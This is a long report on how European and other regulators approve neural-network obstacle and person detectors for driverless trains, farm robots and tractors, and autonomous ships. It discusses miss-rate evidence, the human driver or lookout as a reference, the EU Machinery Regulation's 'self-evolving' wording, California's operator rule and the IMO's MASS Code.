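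For Europe's Rail's *Development of Data Factory toolchain and perform ML AI model training* (2026), engineers further trained a well-established object detector on two public collections of railway images. Europe's Rail's *Release of the Open Data Set* (2026) explains that railways lack open, standardised data covering rare but dangerous events, which makes results hard to compare. The partnership released its own dataset in response. Recordings are unlikely to include many people in front of moving trains, so the 30,000 encounters will have to come mainly from staged scenes or simulation. Europe's Rail's *Testing scenarios and Regional line demonstrations planning* (2026) reports that plans for demonstrations on regional lines had to allow for regulatory as well as technical limits.

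In September 2026, Siemens Mobility, Deutsche Bahn and their partners in another German project, AutomatedTrain, announced that GoA4 was technically possible on regular tracks (Claij, 2026, *Siemens toont haalbaarheid van volledig autonome trein*). The project's stated objective was narrower. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Equipping an Electric Multiple Unit with a Sensor-Based Obstacle Detection System* describes it as demonstrating driverless movements to and from depots with a converted Stuttgart commuter train. Depots are a sensible place to start because trains move slowly there and carry no passengers.

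### The human driver as a reference system

Researchers at the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, part of the Federal Railway Authority, have looked for a simpler way to get approval under the common safety method. Tagiew and Balaji (2025) argue that the method allows simplified approval if a computer vision system has functions and interfaces "similar" to those of the driver it replaces. The driver would then serve as the reference system, and the applicant would not have to prove a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour.

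Comparing a detector with attentive drivers could greatly reduce the evidence required. Suppose measurements showed that these drivers miss one in 50 of the obstacles for which the train could still stop. The detector would then need about 150 encounters without a miss to show that it matches them, instead of 30,000. The detector and the line are the same in both cases, so the choice between two legal ways of accepting a risk can matter more than improving the network.

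Tagiew and Balaji found few published results on how well drivers detect obstacles, which makes it hard to compare a system with a driver. They summarise the results that exist. The comparison is also limited because the system replaces only some of the driver's mental functions. For example, a driver who sees children playing near a broken fence may sound the horn before anyone is on the track. Equal overall miss rates could also occur despite weaknesses in particular conditions, as with the shuttle's retrained detector, so an authority should require separate comparisons for night, fog and different kinds of obstacle.

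The centre also helped to produce the test images in *RailGoerl24* (Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2025), which were taken at a railway test centre in Görlitz and published to support driverless operation on open tracks. It is one of the two collections that Europe's Rail used. Measurements of human drivers would strengthen the reference-system argument more than further images would, and they would be useful to every applicant.

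### Whether railway assessors are ready

EPSF stated in 2023 that it "has no expertise in the field of machine learning" and published its thoughts to start a discussion with people who do. The regulation on the common safety method requires assessment bodies to be competent in risk management and in the parts of the railway that a change affects, but it does not mention machine learning.

EPSF lacked specialists but still asked good questions. It wants applicants to show that the training data represent the conditions of use, and to explain how many tests would be statistically meaningful. It expects the network to stay frozen in service, and a recorder to store the network's inputs so that investigators can replay an accident. Boucault and colleagues add a new windscreen with a different tint and a new type of signal as railway examples of distribution shift. They leave open whether the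 certification needs periodic review. Neither document sets a threshold for deciding when an applicant's answers are good enough.

The companies that took part in safe.trAIn probably have the deepest practical experience in Europe. Röhrig and Walter (2025) describe TÜV Rheinland's share of the work in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht*, and Schäbe, who works there, wrote both of his papers with Braband of Siemens. Few people understand both railway safety and neural networks, and the manufacturers and assessors among them already know each other well. National authorities need their own specialists, or at least shared ones, to judge what this group produces.

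No learned component appears to be authorised to perform a safety function on its own on a European main line today. In 2022, Braband and Schäbe knew of no approval in any industry for AI that takes a safety decision alone. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* reported in September 2026 that railways do not use AI for critical tasks such as detecting obstacles on the track. Learned components can still assist staff, for instance by finding cracks in rails for an engineer to inspect, but EPSF warns that staff cannot correct a component's failure to warn them.

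## Tractors, farm robots and other machinery

In the European Union, a driverless tractor needs type approval from an authority, while a weeding robot counts as machinery, and in most cases its maker may assess it without outside examination. This difference applies even though the two machines may use the same camera and neural network and endanger the same workers.

### Two laws for one field

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 167/2013* (2013) governs type approval for farm and forestry vehicles. EUR-Lex's *Safe agricultural and forestry vehicles* lists four categories: wheeled tractors, tracked tractors, trailers and towed equipment. A tractor must have at least two axles, a design speed of 6 km/h or more, and pulling power as its main function. A weeding robot with a top speed of 4 km/h is therefore classed as machinery, as are excavators and most other construction machines.

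The tractor rules are written for tractors with drivers. They cover the driver's seat and field of view, for example, but contain no test of whether the tractor recognises a person in front of it. *Assessment of Regulation 167/2013 on agricultural vehicles (Mother Regulation) is released* (2022), from CEMA, the association of European farm machinery makers, reports that a study for the European Commission recommended no action on tractor movement while the driver is away from the driving position. No amendment specifically for driverless tractors appears to have followed. A maker could apply under the regulation's exemption for new technology, which resembles the one the Dutch RDW used for Tesla's system.

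Even a good approval of the tractor would not cover equipment the farmer attaches later, such as a six-metre mower from another maker. KAN's *Safety of highly automated, driverless mobile agricultural machinery* (2025) calls for the tractor's safety system to detect the attached equipment and, for example, prevent the tractor from moving off if the combination is unsafe. KAN is a German commission in which employers, employees, public authorities and accident insurers agree on positions about safety standards.

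### What changes for machinery in January 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive based on the assumption that a driver or operator was responsible for a machine's movement. It applies from 20 January 2027, and Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* confirms that this date has not changed.

However, the EU has changed how the AI Act applies to machinery. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, machinery is now in Section B of the Act's Annex I, like cars and trains. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) requires the Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and EUROGIP gives a deadline of 2 August 2028. Makers will therefore need to follow only the Machinery Regulation's own, much shorter provisions on AI for up to a year and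 a half.

Those provisions include rules for autonomous mobile machinery, which can travel and work without an operator's constant involvement. Such a machine must work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles, or do both. Where relevant, it must also have a supervisory function that lets a person monitor it remotely. The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it or send it to a safe position, and only while able to see the working area directly or indirectly. The machine must alert the supervisor to dangerous situations and must not operate while the supervisory function is off.

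The weak point is the supervisor's attention. Suppose each robot stops for a false alarm every 10 hours and for a real person every 2,000 hours (illustrative figures). A supervisor watching ten robots gets about one alarm an hour, and about one in 200 involves a person. After a few weeks of false alarms caused by things like thistles, the supervisor may stop looking closely at the picture before restarting a robot. The regulation does not limit how many machines one person may supervise.

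### Is a frozen network "self-evolving"?

The European Parliament's summary of the regulation lists six categories of machinery that need a third-party assessment, which a notified body carries out, as with trains. Four are conventional, such as vehicle lifts. Item 5 covers safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and item 6 covers machinery with such systems built in. If a robot's person detector does not count as self-evolving, its maker may normally assess it without a third party.

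The wording favours makers of frozen networks, because "self-evolving" suggests behaviour that changes by itself, and a frozen detector's weights don't change. The safety requirements in Annex III use similar language. According to IBF Solutions, which sells software for machine safety assessments, they require the maker to consider hazards that are foreseeable as "an intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour during its life, and a frozen network has no intended evolution.

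The purpose of the rule supports the opposite reading. The recitals justify outside assessment by characteristics such as dependence on data and opacity, which remain when the weights are frozen. Intertek (2025), a testing company, concludes that a system's capabilities matter under the regulation, not solely when it learns. It also says that the vast majority of deployed AI systems are frozen, so items 5 and 6 would cover very little under the narrow reading. This argument deserves an answer, even though testing companies would gain business from the broad reading.

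The narrow reading can also produce odd results. Suppose one robot has a frozen network and a learning algorithm that adjusts its braking threshold after each day's false alarms. Its behaviour is at least partially self-evolving, so a notified body must assess it. A second robot has the same network but a fixed threshold, so its maker can certify it without a notified body. Yet most of the possible faults, such as a training set with no children in it, are the same in both.

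The phrase will probably also determine whether the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to the robot, since the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) lists the need for third-party assessment as one of the two conditions for high-risk classification. A frozen detector that falls outside items 5 and 6 could therefore be exempt from both assessment by a notified body and the requirements due in 2028.

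The Commission's guide to the Machinery Regulation will not be binding, but it could settle the matter in practice. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission released four chapters in November 2026, on subjects such as cybersecurity and vibration. The group writing the Commission's guide had not fully approved the draft chapter on AI safety functions and was still finalising the one on autonomous mobile machines.

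CEMA does not want outside assessment to become the default. CEMA (2024) called for self-certification based on comprehensive risk assessments and argued that farm AI mostly works in low-risk rural settings. CEMA (2025) again pressed for alternatives to imposed third-party validation, without taking a position on frozen networks. It also acknowledged that the technical standards to support makers' risk assessments were still under development, which weakens its case because makers need those standards to assess their own products.

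Until the guide appears, the cautious choice is to treat a frozen person detector as covered. An unnecessary examination takes time and money, but a missing certificate could force the maker to withdraw its machines. Items 5 and 6 apply only when machine learning ensures a safety function, so a maker can also avoid the question by using a conventional laser scanner to stop the robot and the network only to help it choose a path.

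### Can notified bodies do the work?

Under item 6, notified bodies assess only the embedded learning system, not the whole machine, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). This saves work, but someone still has to check the system in the finished machine, because its results depend on details such as the camera's height.

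The recommendations also require bodies that cover items 5 and 6 to meet several of the AI Act's conditions for notified bodies on independence and competence, including having enough staff with experience of the relevant AI systems and data. The auditor clauses for automated cars contain no such reference to machine learning. However, the notified bodies agreed on this recommendation in 2025, before machinery moved to Section B, where the articles it cites do not apply directly. The Commission should restore the competence requirement when it writes the new rules.

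The capacity of the qualified notified bodies is hard to judge. The notified bodies have standing groups for woodworking machines, presses and vehicle lifts, but an ad hoc group drafted the advice on items 5 and 6. If regulators adopted the broad reading, every maker of a learned safety function would need one of the qualified bodies. A shortage of assessors is a reason to phase in this duty, but not to exclude frozen networks from it. Certificates last up to five years, and a maker might want to retrain its detector many times in that period.

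### What the standards cover

ISO 18497:2024 is the main international standard for automated farm machines and replaces the 2018 edition. ISO (2024) describes Part 1 as principles for design and for the information makers give users about safe working. Part 1 excludes forestry and public roads, so it does not cover a driverless tractor crossing a lane between two fields. Part 2 covers obstacle detection and operational limits, according to the final draft's table of contents (ISO, 2024). Part 4 gives principles for verification and validation, which ISO (2024) says are meant to help in writing more specific requirements. A maker that follows these principles may still have to decide how many people its detector is allowed to miss.

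ISO 25119 covers the safety-related parts of control systems in tractors and farm machines. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often people are exposed to it and how well someone could avoid it. These ratings determine the required performance level, from a to e. A driverless machine has no operator in the cab to avoid the harm, so the required level may rise. Like ISO 26262 for cars, the standard mainly concerns faults rather than cases where a detector works as designed but misses a kneeling farmhand.

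ISO 17757 covers autonomous earth-moving and mining machines and relies heavily on controlling who enters their work area. A mine can put a barrier across the haul road and give every authorised vehicle a transmitter. The haul trucks then depend much less on recognising people, much as driverless metros do because their tracks are fenced off.

### Testing whether a machine detects people

In a typical test, testers place a dummy in the machine's path, drive the machine towards it at working speed and measure how far from the dummy the machine stops. They repeat the run with the dummy at the edge of the working width, with the dummy moving in from the side, and in poor light. In slides for the German machine builders' association VDMA, Hummel and Hipp (2024) list French protocols, Japanese test codes, and Australian and British codes of practice.

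The choice of dummy matters more for a neural network than for older sensors. A draft of the 2018 edition of ISO 18497 used a barrel-shaped object as the standard obstacle. In *Using Deep Learning to Challenge Safety Standard for Highly Autonomous Machines in Agriculture* (2016), Kim Steen, Peter Christiansen and colleagues trained a network to find that barrel. The network ignored people in the same images and detected the barrel with a precision of 99.9 per cent in row crops and 90.8 per cent in grass mowing. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, so these figures don't show how many barrels the network missed. Still, the result shows that a camera system could meet the draft's requirement and be useless for protecting people, whereas an ultrasonic sensor would at least respond to both people and the barrel.

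KAN wants test dummies that represent adults and children in everyday clothes, standing, kneeling and lying down. It considers current driver assistance systems on farm machines not safe enough for driverless work.

A dummy lying on bare ground would still leave out the hardest case. Suppose a child lies in wheat 0.9 metres tall, the highest part of her body is 0.3 metres above the ground, and she has flattened the half-metre of wheat in front of her. The camera is at the front of the tractor, 2.5 metres up. Its line of sight has to clear the last standing stalks and drop 0.6 metres within half a metre. The camera is 1.6 metres above the wheat, so it must be within

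1.6 × 0.5 / 0.6 = 1.3 metres

of those stalks, or 1.8 metres from the child. At 8 km/h, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², the tractor needs 2.3 metres to stop. Better training data cannot help, because the child is out of sight until it is too late. At 5 km/h the tractor would need only 1.2 metres, provided that the detector recognised her at once from the small part of her body that was visible.

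### Detection in crops and dust

Field studies suggest that distance is a smaller problem than concealment. Peter Christiansen, Lars Nielsen and colleagues (2016) tested *DeepAnomaly*, a system that uses the uniform look of a field to find anything that stands out. It detected people at 45 to 90 metres better than a standard neural network, and the two performed similarly up to 30 metres. It also processed an image in 25 milliseconds instead of 182. A slow tractor in mown grass needs a detection range far shorter than 90 metres, but a tall crop hides most of a person and leaves the method less to detect.

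Zachary Pezzementi, Trenton Tabor and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing apples and oranges*, built a test from 76,000 labelled images of people in apple and orange orchards and 19,000 images without people. Leaves hid many of the people, and others were in unusual postures. The researchers found that the success of detectors developed for city streets did not carry over directly to orchards. The maker of a farm robot therefore cannot rely on a pedestrian detector's good results in cars.

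Dust affects laser scanners as well as cameras. In *When the Dust Settles*, Tyson Phillips, Nicky Guenther and Ross McAree (2017) found that scanners began to register the dust itself once it blocked somewhat more than a quarter of the light. They then tended to measure the front edge of the cloud instead of the object behind it. The light passes through the dust twice, so if 10 metres of dust lets 70 per cent through each way, only 49 per cent remains after the return trip. With 20 metres of dust, only 24 per cent remains. A machine that stops for every cloud will struggle to finish a dry field, but software that filters out the dust may also filter out a person standing in it. An assessor needs to know how many people a complete machine misses in dust, but few published tests report this.

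### California's operator rule

California regulates the use of driverless tractors at work, whereas the EU regulates their sale. The state's workplace safety code requires self-propelled farm equipment to have an operator "stationed at the vehicular controls" when it moves under its own power. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Petition File No. 571 Board Staff Review* (2019) describes an exception for equipment moving at no more than two miles per hour with an operator within 10 feet of the controls. According to Berg's *Evaluation of Petition No. 571 to amend title 8 section 3441*, federal regulators have no equivalent rule.

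In November 2018, equipment makers asked California's Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board to allow autonomous machines, according to the board's *Amended Petition Decision*. The board refused in May 2019, when there was very little safety data. Monarch Tractor, which built electric tractors that could drive themselves, petitioned in December 2021. Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, told the board that the existing rule covered self-driving tractors even though its text did not mention them. The board rejected the petition by four votes to three in June 2022, according to Precision Farming Dealer (2022).

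Cal/OSHA issued a memo in August 2024 that allows driverless machines if no workers are in the danger zone. A Farm Bureau representative told Rice Farming that many kinds of farm work need people nearby. An advisory committee then met three times, and staff set out four options, described in Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback*:

- allow only light, slow, low-powered machines near people
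- require a safety driver or nearby observer during testing
- require Cal/OSHA's approval for each machine, with reports of accidents and near misses
- take no new regulatory action

Farm groups called the staff's approach too cautious, and a winegrowers' representative warned that hundreds of applications would overwhelm the agency. Worker advocates and safety experts wanted better data and clear safeguards first. By the end of August 2026, the board had not opened a rulemaking or included the subject on any of that year's agendas, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

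Unions want data from Californian farms, but the winegrowers' representative on the committee says existing law prevents anyone from collecting it. He is only partly right, because Cal/OSHA can grant experimental exemptions. In August 2021 it granted one, for up to five years, to two employers using Monarch's tractor, according to the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board. But Monarch laid off 97 workers in November 2025, and a trial on two farms could not have shown much about rare accidents. Other states could supply more data if their accident reports distinguished autonomous tractors from ordinary ones, but Agri-Pulse says they largely do not.

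California's current rule also gives makers little reason to improve their detectors. However good its detector is, a machine must have an operator when it works near people and may run without one in an empty field.

### Does an empty field make a simpler ODD?

A field has no oncoming traffic, the machine moves slowly and people rarely cross its path. If a robot met one person every 2,000 hours and its detector missed one person in 100, it would fail to detect someone once in 200,000 hours. In a farmyard where it met one person an hour, the detector's miss rate would have to be 2,000 times lower to achieve the same result. Driverless work also removes some existing dangers. KAN reports that climbing on and off accounts for at least half of the accidents on manually operated farm machinery.

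If the ODD requires an empty field, someone or something has to check that the field is empty. If the machine does this with its person detector, the ODD depends on the component it was supposed to make less critical. A fence would solve this, but a square field of 10 hectares has a perimeter of almost 1.3 kilometres, and farmers rarely fence wheat fields. KAN points out that the danger zones on farmland are generally accessible to the public. A walker or a child won't know that the robot was approved on the assumption that the field is empty.

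Because robots rarely encounter people, ordinary work also provides little evidence of how often they miss someone. Showing a miss rate of no more than one in 100 takes 300 encounters without a miss, which would require 600,000 hours of ordinary work. A thousand robots working 1,000 hours a year each would reach that total in about seven months, but at a miss rate of one in 100 they would also miss about five people a year.

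The crop matters at least as much as the absence of traffic. A person is easy to find in a field of wheat 20 centimetres tall in April, but by June the same field can hide a child completely. An ODD that specifies only the field's boundaries would treat both months alike. If the ODD also included a limit on crop height, the maker could require the machine to slow to 5 km/h above that height, or not to start until someone has searched the field from the air with a thermal camera.

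## Ships and marine equipment

One vehicle approval can cover a million cars, but the world has only a little over 100,000 seagoing merchant ships. Shipyards often build just a few to the same design, so surveyors inspect each ship individually. Most ships also still have a crew, which makes it fairly easy to introduce a neural network as an aid to the officer on watch and much harder to use one in place of a person.

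In a hypothetical example, a 100-metre cargo ship sails along a coast at 12 knots (about 22 km/h). International rules let the officer on watch act as the only lookout in daylight but not at night, so a sailor joins the officer on the bridge after dark. The owner wants to replace the sailor with cameras and a neural network that detects other vessels.

### Flag states, classification societies and the wheel mark

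The country that registers a ship, called its flag state, is responsible for the ship's safety certificates under SOLAS, the main international convention on ship safety. Few flag states have surveyors in every major port, so most delegate much of the work to classification societies such as DNV, Lloyd's Register and ABS. These societies also write technical rules for hulls and machinery and "class" ships that meet them. Insurers usually require ships to be classed, so a shipowner needs a society even where the flag state does its own surveys.

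Marine equipment such as radars and lifejackets needs type approval, much as car parts do. In the EU, the Marine Equipment Directive (2014/90/EU) covers equipment that needs a flag state's approval under the international conventions. A notified body examines the design and checks production. The maker then puts a wheel-shaped mark on the product, and member states must accept the marked product on ships under their flags. The EU's AI Act adds few requirements for now, because marine equipment falls under Section B of its Annex I.

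The conventions do not require ships to carry a camera-based lookout, so the system cannot get a wheel mark under the directive. The owner can install it as an extra aid with little outside scrutiny, as long as it does not interfere with the required equipment. But the owner has to convince the flag state before using it to replace the sailor on the bridge.

One advantage of individual approval for a learned component is that the surveyor sees the cameras at their actual height on the ship. But if 40 owners install the same network, their flag states may ask for 40 different sets of evidence. Under the IMO's new code for autonomous ships, a certificate also lapses when the ship changes flag, and the new flag state must satisfy itself that the ship complies.

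### At least as effective as a sailor

SOLAS allows a flag state to accept an alternative to a required fitting or arrangement if a trial or other evidence shows that it is at least as effective. Seafarers call this equivalence. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, set out a procedure for these approvals in circular MSC.1/Circ.1455. According to DNV, flag states used this route case by case for autonomous ships while there was no international code. gCaptain, a shipping news site, describes the result as experimental approvals and individual flag-state arrangements.

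A laboratory can easily judge whether two fire doors are equivalent by timing how long each withstands flames. To judge whether a system is equivalent to a human lookout, someone must first measure how often human lookouts miss things, as with train drivers. If sailors miss one unlit boat in 20, the system needs about 60 encounters without a miss to show equivalence by the 3/*n* rule, but if they miss one in 500, it needs about 1,500.

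### The IMO's code for autonomous ships

In May 2026 the IMO adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, after work that began in 2018 with a review of existing conventions (US Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026)). The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. It covers cargo ships under SOLAS, including crewed ones, if they have autonomous or remotely operated functions and the flag state finds the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. The example ship could therefore come under the Code even though only one of its functions is autonomous or remotely operated.

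The Code's technical part is goal-based. Each chapter sets a goal, then functional requirements, and often "expected performances" that show how to meet them. In the case of navigation, the goal is safe navigation, one functional requirement is a means of avoiding collisions in accordance with the international collision regulations, and one expected performance is that decisions to change course or speed are "timely". The Code sets no detection range or permitted miss rate, whereas the car-brake regulation specifies a figure of 70 metres. The flag state and the applicant must agree on such figures for each ship.

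The benchmark throughout is the safety "expected of a conventional ship". It resembles the competent and careful driver in UN Regulation 185, and nobody has defined either in numbers.

A mandatory version is planned for adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026). Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. The IMO wants to base the mandatory version on data collected from ships in service during an "experience-building phase". In May its working group ran out of time to discuss how this phase should work, and the committee postponed the reporting template to its December session. The template matters for learned components because, as on the road, reports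 of collisions and equipment failures alone would not show what the cameras missed.

### Two kinds of limit

The Code separates the limits of a single system from those of the whole ship. Each system has an operational design domain (ODD), as in a car. The ship has an "operational envelope", which combines these ODDs with its route, its connections to shore, the weather and traffic it can handle, and the division of work between people and machines. For traffic, for example, the Code suggests a maximum number of other ships within six nautical miles.

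A system can leave its ODD while the ship stays inside its envelope. If heavy rain makes the example ship's cameras unusable, the ship is in a degraded state under the Code, and it may carry on if an alarm brings the sailor back to the bridge. If nobody can come, the ship leaves its envelope and must enter a predefined fallback state, such as slowing down or anchoring. Choosing that state is harder than for the road shuttle, which stays where it is once it has stopped. A ship without power drifts, and the water may be too deep to anchor.

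The Code also requires the system to detect when it has left its ODD, which is as hard for a learned component at sea as in the shuttle. For example, moonlight on a calm sea may hide a small boat without triggering any alarm.

### The master, the operator and the missing word

Every autonomous ship must have a human master, whatever its mode of operation. The master may work from a remote operations centre ashore, but must be on board if anyone else is. Crew and remote operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" from autonomous functions. A centre may run several ships if the flag states approve its watchkeeping plan, and the Code sets no maximum number. An operator responsible for several ships must divide their attention, like the supervisor of ten farm robots, but usually has more time to react.

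The emphasis on people matches the industry's direction. Michael Kei of the classification society ABS writes in *MASS Momentum* (2026) that the discussion has shifted from fully unmanned ships towards supervised and remotely supported ones.

The Code does not mention AI or machine learning, although IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* announced it as a code for "AI-enabled" ships. Instead, it has a chapter of principles for all software. Software should have a well-defined ODD, remain robust throughout its life and avoid "unintended bias". It should also be "transparent and explainable" for all decision-making processes. Taken literally, that would exclude most neural networks, because nobody can explain why they produce a particular output. The rest of the passage has a more practical aim, which is that the relevant staff understand the technology and its development,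 and that data sources and methods can be audited. An assessor could cite this to request the training data, which Annex III of the EU's regulation on driverless vehicles does not explicitly require.

The rule on software changes is less helpful. The Code calls for an additional survey after major changes, and its examples include updates that may affect the "compatibility, security and stability" of software. A retrained network can meet all three criteria and still miss more boats at dusk than before. These examples are not exhaustive, and a software change should also lead the owner to re-evaluate the ship's concept of operations, so a flag state can demand new tests if it recognises the need.

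### DNV's procedure, step by step

DNV, based in Norway, published DNV-CG-0264, its guideline on autonomous and remotely operated ships, in 2018. DNV applies the 2021 edition, *Autonomous and remotely operated ships*, in agreement with the flag state and acts as an independent verifier for both the flag state and the applicant.

The guideline describes two risk-based assessments, according to DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping*. Concept qualification covers the proposed way of operating the ship, and system qualification covers the technology that makes it possible. Both the guideline and the IMO's Code build on the IMO circular on equivalence. The Code sets out the sequence of steps and documents, which would be roughly as follows for the camera lookout.

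| Step | Main documents | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design | Concept of operations, first risk assessment, proposed basis for approval | The owner describes the night voyages and who watches what |
| Preliminary approval | Full risk assessment, division of tasks, list of departures from existing rules, test plan | The owner proposes how often the system may miss an unlit boat |
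| Testing | Reports from simulation, component tests and full-scale trials | Boats cross ahead of the ship on dark nights |
| Final approval | Final design and the argument for equivalence | The owner compares the system with a sailor |
| Operation | Surveys, and a new risk assessment where assumptions change | The owner replaces a camera |

Writing the test plan is the most important work, because the plan determines what the tests can show. If the plan requires only that the system detect ten boats in ten trials, a system that passes could still miss about 26 per cent of boats. Simulation may support the full-scale trials but not replace them.

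The Code also provides for provisional certificates, which let a ship start operating during the tests with extra safeguards. The sailor could stay on the bridge for a year while the network runs in parallel. If the ship meets two small boats a night on 300 nights, the owner gets data on 600 encounters at no added risk. If the network misses none, that is enough to support a claimed miss rate of at most one in 200. Someone has to record the boats independently, or the log will leave out those that neither the sailor nor the network detected.

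RBAT, one of the risk methods the Code lists, combines the severity of the worst outcome with the effectiveness of the measures that would prevent it. It leaves out probability because, according to EMSA, the EU's maritime safety agency, the probability of such risks is inherently hard to predict. For the camera lookout, the worst outcome is a death, and the other measures are the radar and the officer on watch.

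This is more honest than inventing a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, but it relies heavily on the other measures working when the network fails. DNV, which tested the method for EMSA, reports putting significant effort into how to assess whether those measures are independent of the network. Their independence is doubtful in the example, because a plastic kayak reflects little radar energy and an officer who trusts the system's screen may look out of the window less. Without probabilities, the method could also treat a network that misses one boat in 50 the same as one that misses one in 5,000, if the same measures back up both.

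DNV's AROS class notations for autonomous ships add functional requirements for navigation, engineering, operations and safety. They distinguish between remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy and full autonomy (DNV). Much depends on which category the owner chooses. As decision support, the camera system would advise an officer who remains responsible, as a driver does under UN Regulation 171.

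DNV has two voluntary recommended practices for the network itself. DNV's *Taking AI from hype to real value* describes DNV-RP-0665 as a set of assurance activities and requirements for machine-learning applications. According to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, DNV-RP-0671, on AI-enabled systems, refers to DNV-RP-0665. A certificate under the ship guideline does not by itself show that anyone applied these practices, so a flag state that wants the training data examined should have them written into the test plan.

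Other classification societies follow a similar pattern. Lloyd's Register issued a goal-based code for unmanned vessels in 2017, and Japan's ClassNK published guidelines in 2020 that cover a system's design, installation and operation. The Korean Register also has guidance for autonomous ships. Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) cover learned components directly, but they are a guidance note.

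### HiNAS on the *Prism Courage*

HiNAS is a navigation system from Avikus, a subsidiary of the Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai. It uses AI to recognise nearby vessels, partly from camera images, and its second version can also control the ship's course and speed. In 2022 the gas carrier *Prism Courage* sailed about 20,000 km from Texas through the Panama Canal to South Korea, with HiNAS in control for about half the distance. ABS and the Korean Register monitored the voyage in real time to verify the system's performance, and Avikus planned to seek certification based on the results.

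HD Hyundai reported that HiNAS improved fuel efficiency by about 7 per cent and recognised other ships about 100 times to avoid collisions. Even 100 independent encounters without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 per cent. Most ships on an ocean route broadcast their position by radio and show up clearly on radar, so avoiding them is weak evidence that the cameras work well. The company's headline figures did not include how many vessels the cameras missed or how often the officers intervened.

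These gaps are serious only if someone wants to remove the crew. The crew of the *Prism Courage* stayed on watch, and the voyage was useful evidence that the system could steer safely for weeks and save fuel under their supervision. A certificate based on that evidence would cover navigation assistance. It would not establish that the learned part can replace a lookout, so the owner of the example ship could not use it to send the sailor home.

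*Assuring Safe Implementation of Decision Support Functionality based on Data-driven Methods* (2020) discusses systems that improve an onboard navigator's situational awareness. Systems that assist a navigator still need scrutiny because navigators, like drivers, may supervise less as the systems get better.

### How far away a camera can find a kayak

Small craft are the hardest test for a camera lookout, because they often carry no radio transponder and may barely show on radar. The ship also needs to detect them early, because the IMO's manoeuvring standards allow it to travel up to 15 times its own length in a full-astern stop, and up to 4.5 lengths forward before it has turned through 90 degrees. For the example ship, these limits are 1,500 metres and 450 metres.

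A kayak with its paddler is about 5 metres long and 0.9 metres high. The table shows its side-on size in images from two cameras, each with a 30-degree field of view. The daylight camera's image is 3,840 pixels wide and the thermal camera's is 640 pixels wide.

| Distance | Daylight camera | Thermal camera |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 m | 24 × 4 pixels | 4 × 1 pixels |
| 1,000 m | 36 × 6 pixels | 6 × 1 pixels |
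| 450 m | 80 × 14 pixels | 13 × 2 pixels |

Detectors do much worse on small objects. COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs, counts an object as small if it covers fewer than 1,024 pixels (32 × 32). *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa et al., 2020) reported an average precision of 61.1 for large objects but only 20.5 for small ones. Average precision runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. Newer detectors score higher, and one trained on kayaks would do better than one trained on everyday photographs. But at 1,500 metres the kayak covers at most about 100 pixels even in the daylight camera, a tenth of COCO's limit, and the owner wants to use the system at night.

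Research at sea has often concerned much shorter distances. For their benchmark *MODS* (2021), Borja Bovcon, Jon Muhovič and colleagues collected about 81,000 stereo images from a small unmanned boat, labelled more than 60,000 objects and compared 19 methods. They found that earlier datasets did not capture the complexity of real scenes and that researchers lacked a standard way to score results. They also scored obstacles within 15 metres of the boat separately, because they considered these the most dangerous. That distance suits a slow craft a few metres long, but the cargo ship has to react 30 times farther away, so a maker cannot use good results from small harbour craft as evidence for a ship's lookout.

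The distances also limit what a human supervisor can do. If the system first reports the kayak at 1,000 metres, the supervisor has about 90 seconds before it is too late to turn. An officer on the bridge can respond in that time, but a remote operator who is busy with another ship must first work out which vessel raised the alarm, find the kayak in the picture and decide which way to turn. A longer lens would give more warning but cover less of the horizon, so the ship would need more cameras.

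### Societies that advise and certify

Shipowners choose and pay their classification society, much as carmakers choose and pay a technical service, but the roles overlap even more at sea. DNV states that members of its approval team for autonomous ships also advise flag states in IMO discussions, and calls the team "the best choice to approve and follow-up" such vessels. The societies' international association, IACS, joined Spain, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom in proposing changes to the draft Code (*Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code*, 2026). It also commented on the certificates its members would issue. A society can thus help write a rule, sell a client a service for meeting it, and then decide on the flag state's behalf whether the client has met it.

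DNV replies, fairly, that taking part in the discussions keeps its approval team informed about present and future rules. The team has examined vessels from 7 to 78 metres long, and hardly any flag state has comparable experience. In May, delegates at the IMO noted that many developing countries lack the technical expertise to oversee autonomous ships. Excluding the societies from rule-making would leave it to people who know less about the technology.

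Societies also risk liability and fines. After the tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in 1999, French courts held the Italian society RINA liable for its part in certifying the ship, and France's highest court upheld this in 2012. The European Commission assesses EU-recognised societies at least every two years and can seek fines, which is closer supervision than approval authorities for road vehicles receive. But these checks developed around steel and machinery. An investigator can find traces of corrosion later, but the log may contain no trace of a boat that the network never detected.

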